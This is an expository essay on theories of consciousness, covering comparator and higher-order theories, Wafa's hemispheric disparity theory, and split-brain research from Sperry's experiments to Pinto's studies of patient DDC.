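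Gray replied in *Consciousness and its (dis)contents* (1995) by separating consciousness as such from its contents. He maintained that the contents are the outputs of a comparator and, as he had already said in the original article, that nobody yet had a causal account of how experience relates to the brain and behaviour. This fairly answers the complaint about correlation, because Gray had never claimed to explain why there is any experience. It helps less with the other objections. He widened his description of the brain machinery that does the comparing, which made the hypothesis harder to refute, because each added part is another place where comparison might survive an injury.

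Closer to Truth's *Gray's Brain-Built World-Model* summarises the argument of Gray's 2004 book about what experience is for. He argued that a visual experience takes about a quarter of a second to form, which is too slow to guide the return of a fast tennis serve, so unconscious systems must control the stroke. (In 1995 he had suggested only about 50 milliseconds, a figure that the psychologist Max Velmans (1995) disputed in *The Limits of Neurophysiological Models of Consciousness*.) Gray concluded that experience is useful after the action. Pain usually arrives once the hand has left the hot stove, and it makes the person less likely to touch the stove again. In his view, experience is a single display that combines all the senses, and comparators use it to detect errors made by the unconscious systems. Critics replied that an unconscious record of the same events would work equally well,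 and asked who is supposed to be looking at the display.

### Thoughts about one's own mental states

Gray's comparator checks the perceived world, whereas higher-order theories concern the monitoring of mental states. Seeing a red apple is a first-order state because it is about the apple, while the thought that I am seeing one is a higher-order state because it is about the seeing. According to *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Carruthers and Gennaro, 2026), these theories hold that a mental state is conscious when a higher-order state of the right sort represents it.

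Higher-order theories start from the "transitivity principle", the principle that a conscious state is one its subject is aware of being in. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, think this is hard to deny, since we would not call a pain conscious if the person were wholly unaware of it. They add that the person must be aware of the state as their own, and that this awareness must seem direct. For example, someone who is convinced by a trusted friend that they are jealous becomes aware of their jealousy, but it may remain unconscious.

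Brain damage provides some of the best evidence that conscious and unconscious perception are distinct. The patient D.F. has damage to both temporal lobes and cannot see the shape or orientation of objects, although she still sees colours and textures. She does no better than chance when asked how a slot is tilted, but she turns her hand almost normally when asked to post a letter through it. Some part of her visual system must therefore register the tilt. Higher-order theorists say that this perception is unconscious because no higher-order state represents it. Her case also fits a simpler explanation given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which conscious perceptions are the ones available to belief and thought, and D.F.'s perception of the tilt is available only to the systems that guide movement.

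Higher-order theorists disagree about what kind of state does the monitoring. John Locke and, much later, David Armstrong compared it to perception by an inner sense that scans the outer ones. Peter Carruthers objected that a scanner able to reproduce all the detail of vision would have to be nearly as complex as the visual system, and that nobody has plausibly explained why it would evolve. David Rosenthal argues that the monitoring state is a thought, roughly "I am in such-and-such a state", with no sensory quality of its own.

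The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that such states almost certainly occur in the prefrontal cortex. If so, a visual experience requires a part at the front of the brain to represent a state of the visual areas at the back. This is among the most literal versions of the comparison claim proposed. Nothing has to cross between the hemispheres, since each contains both parts.

### The regress objection

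Rosenthal holds that a perception is conscious only because of a thought about it, and that this thought is normally unconscious. An ordinary experience therefore needs only two levels, which avoids an infinite regress in which each thought needs another to make it conscious. The thought itself becomes conscious only if a third state represents it, and this happens only in introspection, when someone turns their attention to what they are feeling or wanting.

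This stops the regress, but it means that a perception which feels like nothing becomes an experience when an unconscious thought, which also feels like nothing, represents it. It is hard to see how that could happen. Rosenthal points out that when people learn new concepts in a wine-tasting course, wine tastes different to them afterwards. If new concepts can change an experience, he argues, then it is plausible that thoughts which apply such concepts make the difference between having an experience and not having one. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "oaky" describes the wine and not the drinker's experience of it. The example is evidence that concepts affect perception, which a first-order theorist can accept.

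The unconscious thoughts would also have to be very numerous or very complicated, because each detail of an experience needs a thought to represent it. Someone who looks down on a city from a tower seems to see trees, roads, cars and people all at once. Carruthers avoids this problem by requiring only that a perception be available to higher-order thought. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that this counts too many perceptions as conscious. Most people can become aware of the feeling in their left foot as soon as someone mentions it, but that doesn't mean they were conscious of it before. Weisberg and Rosenthal also doubt that we see as much as we think we do. People grasp a dense grove as a group, without taking in the colour and shape of each tree, and they are surprised to learn how little detail they see outside the centre of their gaze.

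### When the monitor is wrong, or monitors nothing

A perception and the higher-order thought about it can disagree. Suppose my visual system registers red, but my higher-order thought is that I am seeing green. If the thought determines what the experience is like, I experience green, and the perception of red has no effect on how things seem to me. Now suppose I have the thought that I am seeing green but no perception at all. Rosenthal appears to accept that I would still experience green. The philosophers Ned Block and Joseph Levine regard cases like these as a serious problem, because the theory is meant to explain what makes a mental state conscious, and in the second case there is an experience but no state for the thought to make conscious.

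The problem of misrepresentation matters even more if we want to know whether consciousness is a relation, because a relation needs at least two things. If a higher-order thought is enough for experience when its target is missing, then experience depends on one state in one part of the brain, and the theory is no longer a version of the comparison claim. Brown (2019), in *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of*, calls theories that accept this consequence "non-relational". Other theorists combine the higher-order and first-order contents in a single mental state, partly to deal with misrepresentation. This keeps both elements but makes it less clear that one part of the brain is monitoring another.

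The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science offers an easier solution, in which a theorist stipulates that the higher-order state never misrepresents its target or lacks one. This would save the definition, but it seems unwise as a claim about brains. If the two states occur in different places, an injury could presumably destroy one and leave the other, and a theory of consciousness should predict what the patient would then experience.

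The same encyclopedia also argues that misrepresentation really happens. In experiments on change blindness, people fail to notice an obvious change in a picture. They think they still see the old version, even though there is evidence that their visual system has registered the new one. On a higher-order theory, how things seem to them differs from what they perceive. An example from Fred Dretske suggests another reading. He imagined someone who looks carefully at two pictures, one of which has an extra spot, and sees the spot without realising that it is the difference between them. People in a change blindness experiment might likewise experience the new version and fail to notice that it is new. It is hard to tell from their reports which reading is right, because someone who hasn't noticed a change will describe what they remember.

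### Two hemispheres compared to two eyes

In Wafa's hemispheric disparity theory, the two processes are in different hemispheres. The name refers to the slight difference between the two eyes' views of a scene, which the brain uses to see depth. Wafa suggests that the hemispheres also have different, overlapping views of one reality, and that the human mind depends on having both. The social psychologist Alexander Durig also looks for consciousness in the relationship between the hemispheres. Closer to Truth reports that he bases it on two hemispheres that are aware of each other.

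In the first three of his ten postulates, Wafa proposes that either hemisphere can produce some form of experience, that each has a basic map of both sides of the body and the world, and that the "conscious-mind" requires two differing representations of the self, one in each hemisphere. Each hemisphere's detailed maps for sensation and movement cover only one side, so the basic map lets its higher networks work with the whole world.

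Wafa divides the conscious-mind, the appreciation of one's own experience over time, between the hemispheres. In this theory, the right hemisphere provides an integrated sense of self, present in the moment and continuous with its surroundings. The left places that self on a timeline with a past and a future. Wafa proposes that these two high-level processes reflect on each other, whereas in most higher-order theories a high-level state represents a lower one, such as a perception.

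Wafa illustrates the process with geometry. A point has no length or width, so nobody can see one, and he attributes the ability to think about it to the left hemisphere. When someone draws a dot on paper, the right hemisphere has a real object to place in a context. A second dot suggests a line between them, which the left hemisphere can analyse as infinitely many points, and the process continues to squares and cubes. The illustration makes the idea easier to follow but is not evidence for it. His evidence concerns differences between the hemispheres. For example, he cites a hypothesis that the left auditory cortex analyses sound in windows of about 30 milliseconds and the right in windows of about 200. Even if all these differences are real, they support specialisation but don't show that a special kind of consciousness requires both hemispheres.

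It is also unclear how much the hemispheres have to interact. Wafa says that the conscious-mind does not depend on the corpus callosum and that its unity is only apparent. On this account, the hemispheres seem to form one mind because they control different things and share a body and an environment. When one acts, the other can perceive the result and update its own representation of the world. This explains why a split-brain patient might seem unified, and Wafa prefers it to Michael Gazzaniga's idea of a conscious "interpreter" in the left hemisphere. But the two representations can then influence each other through the outside world, as two people's do, and we would not normally say that two people who respond to each other's actions share a single mind.

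Wafa's first and third postulates imply, though he doesn't say so, that people with one hemisphere should have experiences but lack the conscious-mind. Someone with only a right hemisphere might feel fully present but be unable to place themselves in a past and a future, while someone with only a left hemisphere might have the timeline without the integrated self. Yet Wafa accepts that hemispherectomy patients have full and unified experience, and he makes no exception for the conscious-mind. He could say that the remaining hemisphere learns to produce both representations, particularly if the patient lost the other hemisphere early in life. The conscious-mind would then require two differing representations but not two hemispheres, and the theory would lose its most distinctive claim. Tests of memory and self-awareness in these patients could help determine whether they lack the conscious-mind.

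### The thermostat objection

A thermostat compares the actual temperature with a target and sets its output according to the difference, and presumably it feels nothing. This is consistent with the claim that experience requires comparison. But theorists usually also want to explain experience, and the thermostat example shows that comparison can't be the whole explanation.

A conscious person's brain can monitor its own thinking without producing experience, so we can't solve the problem by saying that comparisons produce experience when they happen in a brain. For example, most people have given up on a difficult problem and had the solution come to them later. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science argues that unconscious thinking must have produced the solution, and that the brain must have unconsciously monitored the steps for relevance.

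Velmans objects more generally that, whatever function a theorist connects with consciousness, we can explain how it works and why it is useful without mentioning consciousness. He applies this even to the function he favours himself, the spread of selected information through the brain. If he is right, the difficulty that the thermostat raises for comparator theories also applies to workspace theory.

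One response is to limit what the theory explains. A theory of contents is meant to explain why a person is conscious of the kettle and not of the pressure of their shoes, while a theory of consciousness as such is meant to explain why they are conscious of anything. Gray offered only a theory of contents. He thought that experience could not be identical to any function, including comparison, partly because some people with synaesthesia see colours when they hear words. He argued that hearing and sight produce the same experience of colour in these people, although the two have different functions. Wafa's theory is also limited, because its first postulate assumes that each hemisphere can produce experience. The rest of the theory is about what having two hemispheres adds.

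Higher-order theorists are more ambitious, so they need a better answer to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's question of why thinking about a mental state should make it conscious when thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that the relevant thought is about oneself. I can think of myself as being in a state of seeing, but it isn't clear what it would be to think of myself as being in the state of a rock. A person might, however, think of themselves as being in some state of their liver, and that would not make the liver state conscious either. Weisberg and Rosenthal say that human beings may be built in such a way that liver states can't trigger the right kind of direct awareness. This explains why such awareness is never about the liver, but not why it should make anything conscious.

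Higher-order theorists appeal to the transitivity principle, which says that a state's being like something for me consists in my being aware, in the right way, that I am in it. They conclude that explaining how a brain represents its own states in this way leaves nothing more to explain, and that a thermostat has no experience because it represents only the temperature. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar rejects this principle. He thinks a conscious state is one that makes its subject feel a certain way, which need not involve any awareness of the state. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that unconscious anxiety can also affect how someone feels. But if Stoljar is right, higher-order theories explain a kind of self-awareness, and a baby or an animal without it might still be in pain.

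Dennett agrees that a single comparator is mindless, so he denies that Gray's comparator could be the seat of consciousness. But he thinks any theory without miracles must build consciousness out of such mindless operations, spread across a large system. On his view, no one place has to bring everything together, and a content is conscious because of how later processes deal with it. If he is right, losing one comparator should change a patient's experience without ending it, which would explain how people with hippocampal damage can still see.

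## The first split-brain patients and the case for two minds

In 1860, the German psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that cutting a person's corpus callosum would turn one self into two, much as cutting a worm in half produces two worms. According to Schechter (2018) in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, the British psychologist William McDougall believed in something like a soul and expected his consciousness to remain single after such a cut. So he asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if McDougall ever became incurably ill, but the operation never took place.

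The first operations seemed to support McDougall. Around 1940, the surgeon William van Wagenen cut the corpus callosum in about 28 people with epilepsy. The neurologist Andrew Akelaitis examined them at length and found very little wrong. By 1949 a neurophysiologist could joke that the corpus callosum's only demonstrable function was to spread seizures. Schechter thinks Akelaitis missed so much partly because van Wagenen probably left some fibres intact, and partly because nobody had yet worked out how to test such patients. Akelaitis did report in 1945 that some patients seemed to want to do one thing while their bodies did another.

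In the 1950s, Ronald Myers and Roger Sperry developed a way to test each hemisphere separately in animals. They cut both the corpus callosum and the optic chiasm, where half the fibres from each eye cross to the other side of the brain. Each eye then sent signals only to the hemisphere on its own side, so an eye patch effectively blinded one hemisphere. An animal could learn to choose circles over crosses with one eye open and the reverse with the other, and neither lesson interfered with the other.

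### A test that went better with one hand

In 1962, the surgeon Philip Vogel operated on Bill Jenkins, a 48-year-old war veteran known in the scientific literature as W.J. Vogel's colleague Joseph Bogen wanted to test Jenkins formally. Vogel dismissed the idea. Sperry did too at first, asking what theory the results could refute. Bogen and Sperry's student Michael Gazzaniga went ahead anyway and found a psychologist to give W.J. standard intelligence tests.

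In one of these, W.J. had to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. Using both hands, he scored zero. Bogen suggested that he use one hand at a time, and with his left hand alone W.J. copied the patterns quickly, presumably because his right hand was no longer getting in the way. The psychologist, who was testing W.J. as a whole person, objected that people were supposed to use both hands. Bogen and Gazzaniga were trying to test W.J.'s right hemisphere, which mainly controls the left hand and is usually better at spatial tasks.

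Gazzaniga, Bogen and Sperry (1962) reported in *Some functional effects of sectioning the cerebral commissures in man* that early tests of W.J., unlike previous studies of patients, tended to support the findings from cats and monkeys. Vogel's later patients in California became the main subjects of this research.

### One trial, from flash to answer

Vogel had no medical reason to cut the optic chiasm, so an eye patch could not limit what his patients saw to one hemisphere. The researchers instead flashed images briefly to one side of the visual field, and they found ways to separate other senses too. Smells go mainly to the hemisphere on the same side as the nostril, so an experimenter can seal one nostril and hold a rose under the other. Each ear sends sound to both hemispheres, but when different speech plays in each ear at once, each hemisphere suppresses the weaker signal, which comes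 from the ear on its own side.

Schechter describes a trial that Sperry published in 1968. The patient looks at a cross in the middle of a screen. A dollar sign flashes on the left and a question mark on the right, so his right hemisphere receives the dollar sign and his left hemisphere the question mark. When the experimenter asks what he saw, he says a question mark. When asked about the left side, he says he saw nothing there or doesn't know. The experimenter asks him to close his eyes, puts a pencil in his left hand and tells him to draw what he saw. He draws a dollar sign. With his eyes still closed, he says without hesitation that he has drawn a question mark. Then he opens his eyes, sees the dollar sign and corrects himself. He may say he drew it by mistake, though he will admit that there might have been a dollar sign on the screen.

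The information about the dollar sign eventually reached the left hemisphere, which controls speech, but only by leaving the brain. It travelled from the right hemisphere to the left hand, then to the paper, and back in through the eyes. This causal account is fairly uncontroversial. Schechter contrasts it with another description of the same trial, in which the right hemisphere saw the dollar sign and knew what it was drawing, while the left hemisphere saw only the question mark and was startled by the drawing. People disagree about the second description because it treats each hemisphere as something that sees and knows.

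Patients can also defeat the method by cross-cueing. If an experimenter flashes "CAT" on the left and asks for the word, a patient may use his left index finger to trace the letters on the back of his right hand, where the left hemisphere can feel them.

When such tricks were prevented, the results were consistent. *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* (Sperry, 1977) reports the same separation between pointing and naming for vision, touch, smell and hearing. Responses from the right hemisphere likewise showed no knowledge of what only the left had received. The right hemisphere also had some language. In one patient it understood single spoken words about as well as an average eleven-year-old, and in another about as well as an average sixteen-year-old. These scores were only two years below those of the left hemisphere in the same patients.

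### Two faces in the same place

In 1972, Jerre Levy, Colwyn Trevarthen and Sperry made composite pictures by joining the left half of one person's face to the right half of another's. The patient looked at the nose, so each hemisphere received half of a different face. According to Sperry, each hemisphere automatically filled in the missing half and perceived a whole, symmetrical face. He concluded that the patient perceived two different things in the same place at the same time, which an intact brain does not do.

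Patients usually went by the right half of the face when they had to name it, and by the left half when they had to pick out a matching picture. De Haan and colleagues point out that patients matched the left half whichever hand they used, which complicates a neat division between a speaking hemisphere and a pointing one. If the right hand belonged to a separate agent in the left hemisphere, it should have pointed to the other face. Perhaps the right hemisphere took charge of matching and controlled both arms well enough to point. Perception was clearly divided, but control of the body was less so. This difference became much more important in a 2017 study of patients who could respond to both visual fields with either hand.

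### Photographs of oneself

By the mid-1970s, some critics accepted that the right hemisphere might have a simple kind of awareness but denied that it had a self. To test this, Sperry and Eran Zaidel used a contact lens Zaidel had designed. A small screen attached to the lens moved with the eye and always blocked the same half of the visual field, so a patient could examine pictures for much longer than a flash allowed. Two patients, L.B. and N.G., looked at sets of photographs that included themselves, their relatives, their pets and famous people.

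Both patients could find their own photograph with either hemisphere. When only his right hemisphere received the pictures, L.B., who was 21, gave a thumbs-up to Churchill and a ballet scene and a thumbs-down to Hitler and a war scene. He also gave himself a thumbs-down, with a wide, sheepish grin that Sperry took as a sign of self-consciousness. These judgements agreed with the ones L.B. gave in words when his left hemisphere could see the pictures. Sperry, Eran Zaidel and the psychologist Dahlia Zaidel published a longer account of this work in 1979.

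Recognising a photograph of oneself doesn't prove that the recognition is conscious, but the grin and the consistent preferences are hard to explain as mere shape matching.

The same tests showed that the separation was incomplete. When a patient's own face appeared unexpectedly to the right hemisphere, the emotion quickly affected the patient's speech. The patient exclaimed in a changed tone, but referred to the picture only as "something nice" or "whatever it was". Given several guesses, the patient eventually asked, "Was it me?" and settled on that answer with satisfaction. Dahlia Zaidel's *A View of the World from a Split-Brain Perspective* describes a young man who had been calmly failing to name simple shapes on his left. When a swastika appeared there, he sat back and demanded to know what it was. He called it terrible and awful, but could never say what he had been shown.

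Sperry thought the emotion crossed through the brainstem. He left open whether it was a single experience spanning both sides or whether activity on one side triggered a second, separate emotion on the other. Fechner's worm doesn't help answer this question, because its halves no longer share anything.

### P.S. and the Scrabble letters

The brain researcher Donald MacKay set a more demanding standard, arguing that a split brain is not a split mind unless each half has its own way of assigning values, setting goals and deciding what matters most. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, thought they had found a patient who met it. P.S. was a right-handed boy who had suffered severe seizures since the age of two, which began in his left temporal lobe. His surgeon had cut the whole corpus callosum in January 1976. His right hemisphere could not produce speech, but it understood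 language unusually well and could guide his hand to spell out answers with Scrabble letters.

The experimenter asked a question aloud but said "blank" in place of the key word or words, then flashed what was missing to the left of P.S.'s gaze for 100 to 150 milliseconds, so his left hemisphere heard only an incomplete question. When the experimenter asked "Who blank?" and flashed "are you?", P.S. spelled "Paul", his name. He spelled "Liz" for his favourite girl, "car" for his hobby and "Sunday" for tomorrow. He could not say the flashed words aloud. When asked in the same way what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", but in conversation he often said that he would be a draftsman, and he said so again shortly after the session.

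The answer about the job is the most quoted but perhaps the least impressive, since many boys want to be racing drivers on some days and something else on others. The method matters more, because P.S. had to produce each answer himself, without a list to choose from, and he did so although he couldn't report the question. He spelled mostly with his left hand, but his right hand occasionally helped, which could mean that his left hemisphere contributed or that his right hemisphere had some control over both arms.

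LeDoux and colleagues also had each hemisphere rate words. In the first test, P.S. pointed to a number from 1 for "good" to 7 for "bad", and the ratings for words flashed to his right hemisphere were consistently closer to "bad". About a month later, he rated 16 words about his own life on a five-point scale, and the two hemispheres gave the same rating for 12 of them. P.S. was calm on a day when the ratings agreed and hard to manage on a day when they conflicted, and LeDoux and colleagues wondered whether the disagreement had made him anxious. The idea is intriguing, but it is based on very few sessions with one boy, and both the words and the scale changed between the two tests.

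They cautioned that P.S. showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, not what normally does. His early seizures may well have changed where his brain processed language. They were less careful in saying that evidence of consciousness was lacking in every other split-brain patient whose right hemisphere had little language. Sperry reported that same year that L.B. had expressed preferences with thumb signals, without any spelling.

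### A guessing game between the hemispheres

MacKay remained unconvinced. In 1982, he and Valerie MacKay reported experiments with another patient, J.W., also known as Joe. They flashed a digit on J.W.'s left, where he couldn't name it, and taught him to play a guessing game with himself. He guessed a number aloud, and his left hand pointed up if the digit was higher and down if it was lower. This way, he was able to say the right number.

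The MacKays saw J.W. as a single agent, even though his hemispheres could play a game with each other as two people would. They distinguished between two levels of control. The lower level pursues a goal and corrects errors, while the higher level evaluates the goals themselves and can change them. They accepted that J.W.'s lower level was divided, but argued that two independent wills would also need separate higher levels, each with its own priorities and the power to revise them. They would have expected signs of this, perhaps one hemisphere trying to change the purpose of the game while the other wanted to continue. J.W. showed no such signs, although his hemispheres exchanged a good deal of information and instruction.

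This result is weak evidence either way. The experimenters had set J.W. a task, and two cooperative people would also have done it without arguing about its purpose. De Haan and colleagues suggest a different objection to counting two players. J.W. may have known the number all along and only had trouble putting it into words, so the game helped him find the right word.

### Gazzaniga's interpreter

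In another trial, J.W. saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand. His comments showed he didn't know why. Patients in this situation often give an explanation anyway. In the best-known example, P.S. saw a chicken's foot on his right and a snowy scene on his left. He chose a chicken to go with the foot and a shovel to go with the snow. When asked about the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out the chicken coop.

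P.S. believed his false explanation, which neurologists call a confabulation. Gazzaniga attributed such explanations to an "interpreter", a process in the left hemisphere that constantly fits a person's actions and feelings into a single story. P.S.'s left hemisphere had received the image of the chicken's foot but not the snow, so the coop was a sensible guess once the shovel was in view. If the interpreter also shapes a patient's sense of self, his report that he feels like one person may be another plausible story about a brain he can only partly observe.

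That weakens the patients' testimony as evidence for a single mind, but it isn't evidence for two. The interpreter would have explained the shovel the same way if an entirely unconscious process had chosen it. The habit also seems limited. Zaidel knew the California patients for more than 25 years and never saw them confabulate in ordinary conversation, only when an experimenter asked them to name something that their left hemispheres had not received. Even in the laboratory, they didn't always invent a reason. Sperry reports that a patient watching his left hand at work might ask, "Now, why did I do that?"

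### Sperry's inference to two streams of consciousness

Sperry admitted that no experiment could prove directly that the right hemisphere was conscious. Like Bayne after him, he based his case on how much it could do. It could learn, remember, reason about space, make choices and react with emotion, "all at a characteristically human level". Since the patient's speech showed no direct knowledge of what the right hemisphere had perceived, he inferred that the experiences on each side were separate.

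The argument must also rule out the possibility that a single stream of consciousness moves back and forth between the hemispheres, leaving each one unconscious while the other is active. Sperry looked for signs that both were conscious at once. Patients could read aloud or whistle while sorting blocks. The tasks interfered little with each other if they used different hemispheres, but severely if they used the same one. While the right hemisphere worked on a problem, patients often kept talking about whatever the left could observe. And when a patient gave a spoken answer that the right hemisphere had the information to reject, he sometimes frowned or shook his head in disgust.

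The head-shaking is the most persuasive of these, because the patient reacts to an error while making it. Doing two tasks at once is weaker evidence, since people with intact brains can whistle while sorting blocks, and one task may run unconsciously. Sperry also noticed facts that fit the switching view. Some patients became so absorbed in a task for one hemisphere that he wondered whether consciousness had moved there completely. After long testing on one side, the idle hemisphere sometimes needed several trials before it worked properly again.

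Sperry concluded that split-brain surgery leaves "two conscious minds or selves within the one cranium". Others, including the neurophysiologist John Eccles and the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, thought a single conscious self survived, either in the speaking left hemisphere or in a system in the intact brainstem. Bogen and the philosopher Roland Puccetti went further than Sperry and argued that everyone has two minds even without surgery, a view that the physician Arthur Wigan had defended in 1844.

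Sperry disagreed with them about the intact brain. He thought that a healthy person has one consciousness spanning both hemispheres, and that signals in the corpus callosum are part of it, just as signals within a hemisphere are. This is a relational theory of ordinary experience, but it does not support the interhemispheric claim, because Sperry held that experience continues in both hemispheres when they lose most of their communication.

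### Ordinary life and the left hand

If a split brain has two minds, it is surprising that people so rarely notice the second. The California patients walked, cooked, swam, cycled and played the piano as they had before surgery. They told jokes with proper punch lines, and one woman liked to say that she was smarter than her husband because she had two brains. Their personalities changed little. De Haan and colleagues think a conscious but mute right hemisphere would probably have made itself known in daily life.

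Sperry replied that ordinary life hides the division. The eyes move, so both hemispheres soon see the whole scene. Both also hear the same conversation and feel the same face. He compared the result to twinning, with two minds that attend to the same things and want much the same things most of the time. This explains why a patient appears unified, but it also means that no behaviour could prove there are two minds when the two agree. Sperry accepted this, and acknowledged that he was extrapolating from cases in which the hemispheres behaved differently.

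Another possible reply is that the left hemisphere runs the patient's daily life almost alone. Zaidel thinks this is largely true of conversation but not of movement. When she and Sperry asked patients to carry out spoken commands with each hand, they had some trouble with the left hand and none with the right. If the left hemisphere controlled both arms, patients should have done as well with the left hand. Zaidel infers that structures beneath the cortex coordinate old, habitual skills. But patients had great difficulty learning new tasks that required each hand to adjust to the other, such as drawing with an Etch A Sketch, where one knob moves the line across and the other moves it up and down.

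Daily life was also less normal than it looked. Zaidel's patients had poor memory for recent events, forgot where they had parked and lost their way in a laboratory they knew well. They gave up reading novels because they could not keep track of the story. Most said that they had stopped dreaming. They spoke of bereavement or a spouse's infidelity in a factual tone, with little visible sadness or anger. These changes are evidence that losing the connection between the hemispheres does some harm, but a person with one mind could have all of them, and the patients' long histories of epilepsy may have contributed. Nobody has observed their behaviour at home in much detail.

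The best everyday evidence for a second mind comes from conflicts between the hands, like those Akelaitis had noticed. One hand would button a shirt while the other unbuttoned it, or the right hand would turn on a tap and the left would turn it off. One patient complained that her left hand took the cigarette out of her mouth while she was smoking. Zaidel says that most such reports came from the first few months after surgery, although milder conflicts sometimes lasted for years. Schechter says that patients often complain about the left hand even after recovery, for example because it takes goods off supermarket shelves when they don't intend to buy them.

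Koch describes a more disturbing case, which the neurologist Victor Mark filmed. Mark asked a woman how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand reached over and forced them down. After several more attempts, she held up three fingers on her right hand and one on her left at the same time. When Mark pointed this out, she said that her left hand often did things on its own. Her hands began to fight, and she burst into tears.

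Koch concludes that such patients have two conscious minds. The film is closer to what MacKay asked for than the guessing game was, because the woman's left hand interfered with an answer that her right hand was already giving. But strokes, including those that damage the corpus callosum, can also make a hand act against its owner's wishes, and people don't usually conclude that the patient has acquired a second mind. Someone who thinks the woman has one mind can say that her brain had started two incompatible movements and that she was distressed because she couldn't stop either. To choose between these accounts, we would need to know whether her left hand's answer expressed a belief about her seizures, but Mark could ask only the hemisphere that was already talking to him.

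## Split-brain patients who could respond to both visual fields with either hand

In the classical experiments, a split-brain patient's answer depended on which part of the body gave it. One patient's left hand drew a dollar sign while he said he had seen a question mark. In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), the psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues described two patients whose hands and speech agreed. They concluded that cutting the corpus callosum divides perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

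Researchers call these patients DDC and DDV. *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) reports that surgeons removed DDC's whole corpus callosum and most of his anterior commissure. He has no other brain damage and his IQ is normal. DDV also had a complete callosotomy, which scans confirmed in both patients. *One Brain. Two Minds?* (Rosen, 2018) reports that both had surgery as young adults and that Pinto's team tested them at least ten years later.

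### Left hand, right hand or speech

In the first experiment, a stimulus appeared in one half of the visual field while an eye tracker checked that the patient was looking at the centre of the screen. The patient then indicated whether anything had appeared, and where, using the left hand, the right hand or speech. Rosen reports that both patients detected the stimuli almost perfectly and located them far better than chance with all three kinds of response. No kind of response worked better for one half of the visual field than for the other. The classical account, by contrast, predicts success only when the stimulus and the response involve the same hemisphere.

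In harder tasks, DDC could not tell whether two shapes or pictures were the same when they appeared on opposite sides, although he could when both were on one side. De Haan and colleagues report that he was much better at matching a single picture to a sample when it was on the left, and to a name when it was on the right. We would expect this if each hemisphere processed its own half of the scene and had its usual strengths. Yet he kept the left-side advantage in visual matching even when he answered aloud or with his right hand.

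Pinto's team also asked DDC how confident he was. He was more confident when he was right, which suggests he knew what he had seen and wasn't guessing from unconscious perception. The kind of response made no difference even on the trials where he was confident. Both patients said they saw the whole visual field and controlled their whole body, and that their conscious unity had not changed since the operation. Neuroskeptic, in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness*, recommends some skepticism about these statements, and Gazzaniga's work on the interpreter gives a reason for it.

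The results were less new than the headlines suggested. In 1994, Zohar Eviatar and Eran Zaidel found that split-brain patients could identify a letter in either visual field with either hand, but mostly could not compare letters across the two fields. Sperry had also mentioned exceptions to the classical pattern. But much of the evidence for split minds was descriptive, as Jarrett (2017) points out in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*. Pinto's team systematically varied how patients responded, over many trials and several tasks.

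### One subject with two separate streams

In *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017), Pinto, Edward de Haan and Victor Lamme propose that a split-brain patient is a single conscious agent who sees both halves of the visual field and controls the whole body, but whose brain doesn't combine the two halves. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film with the sound and picture out of sync. The viewer experiences both, but they don't fit together.

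The comparison helps, but someone watching such a film can notice that the sound is late. If, as proposed, DDC experiences a circle on the left and a square on the right at the same time, it is hard to see why he can't tell that they differ.

Defenders of the proposal can cite experiments in which people with intact brains follow several moving objects at once. Each hemisphere seems to track the objects on the opposite side independently, yet the person has the impression of seeing them all. This shows that independent processing is compatible with a single subject. The experiments are a weaker precedent for DDC, because the people in them still have a corpus callosum that lets them compare what they see on the two sides.

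The Oxford University Press article on the study makes the strong claim that conscious unity does not require connections between cortical areas. If this is right, it is evidence against theories that explain unity by a massive exchange of information across the cortex, especially integrated information theory, which more firmly predicts two conscious subjects in a split brain.

But the experiments show only that information about both fields reaches all three kinds of response. A supporter of Tononi's theory could accept all of DDC's answers and still count two subjects, joined by links too weak to merge them. Workspace theorists could say that the answer crossed to the other hemisphere, which then broadcast it. Both theories would face a much more serious problem if someone showed that DDC is a single subject.

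### Confident about a comparison he couldn't make

Pinto and colleagues tested DDC again in 2023 to investigate why he could report on either side but not compare the two. In their first experiment, two shapes, each a square, a circle or a triangle, appeared for 0.12 seconds. On half of the 144 trials, the shapes were on opposite sides of the centre, and on the other half, both were on the same side. DDC said whether the shapes were the same or different and rated his confidence from 1 to 3.

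When both shapes were on the same side of the centre, he did better than chance, and he was more accurate when he was more confident. When they were on opposite sides, he did no better than chance, however confident he was. Yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of the opposite-side trials, compared with 21 per cent of the same-side trials. He also said the task was easier when the shapes were on opposite sides.

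Part of the explanation may be that the shapes on opposite sides were closer to the centre of DDC's gaze. Each was 7 degrees away, whereas one shape in each same-side pair was 21 degrees away, where vision is less sharp. People with intact brains also tend to find the more central arrangement easier. His confidence may have reflected how well he saw the shapes rather than how well he could compare them. Either way, his feeling of a complete, unified view was a poor guide to whether his brain had combined the two sides. This weakens the evidence from patients in the 2017 study who said their consciousness was unified.

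This is also hard to explain if DDC has two minds, because the mind that spoke would have seen only one shape, and we might expect it to say so. Pinto and colleagues suggest that some process may have filled in the other half of the scene, as in the older experiments with composite faces. They also consider that DDC might have a form of anosognosia, an unawareness of his own deficit. They prefer the explanation that an intact brain combines the two halves of the scene automatically and unconsciously through the splenium, and that DDC still relies on this process even though he has lost it. They suspected that he could use a slower, conscious route if a task forced him to.

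In the second experiment, a square or a circle appeared on one side. Once DDC was looking at the centre again, an X or a question mark appeared on the same side or the opposite one. He had to answer "X" if he saw an X, and name the earlier shape if he saw a question mark. He was right on 80.8 per cent of trials when the two stimuli were on opposite sides and 74.2 per cent when they were on the same side. On the question-mark trials alone, he scored 68.7 and 58.7 per cent. In a control test, he still could not compare the same stimuli when they appeared simultaneously on opposite sides.

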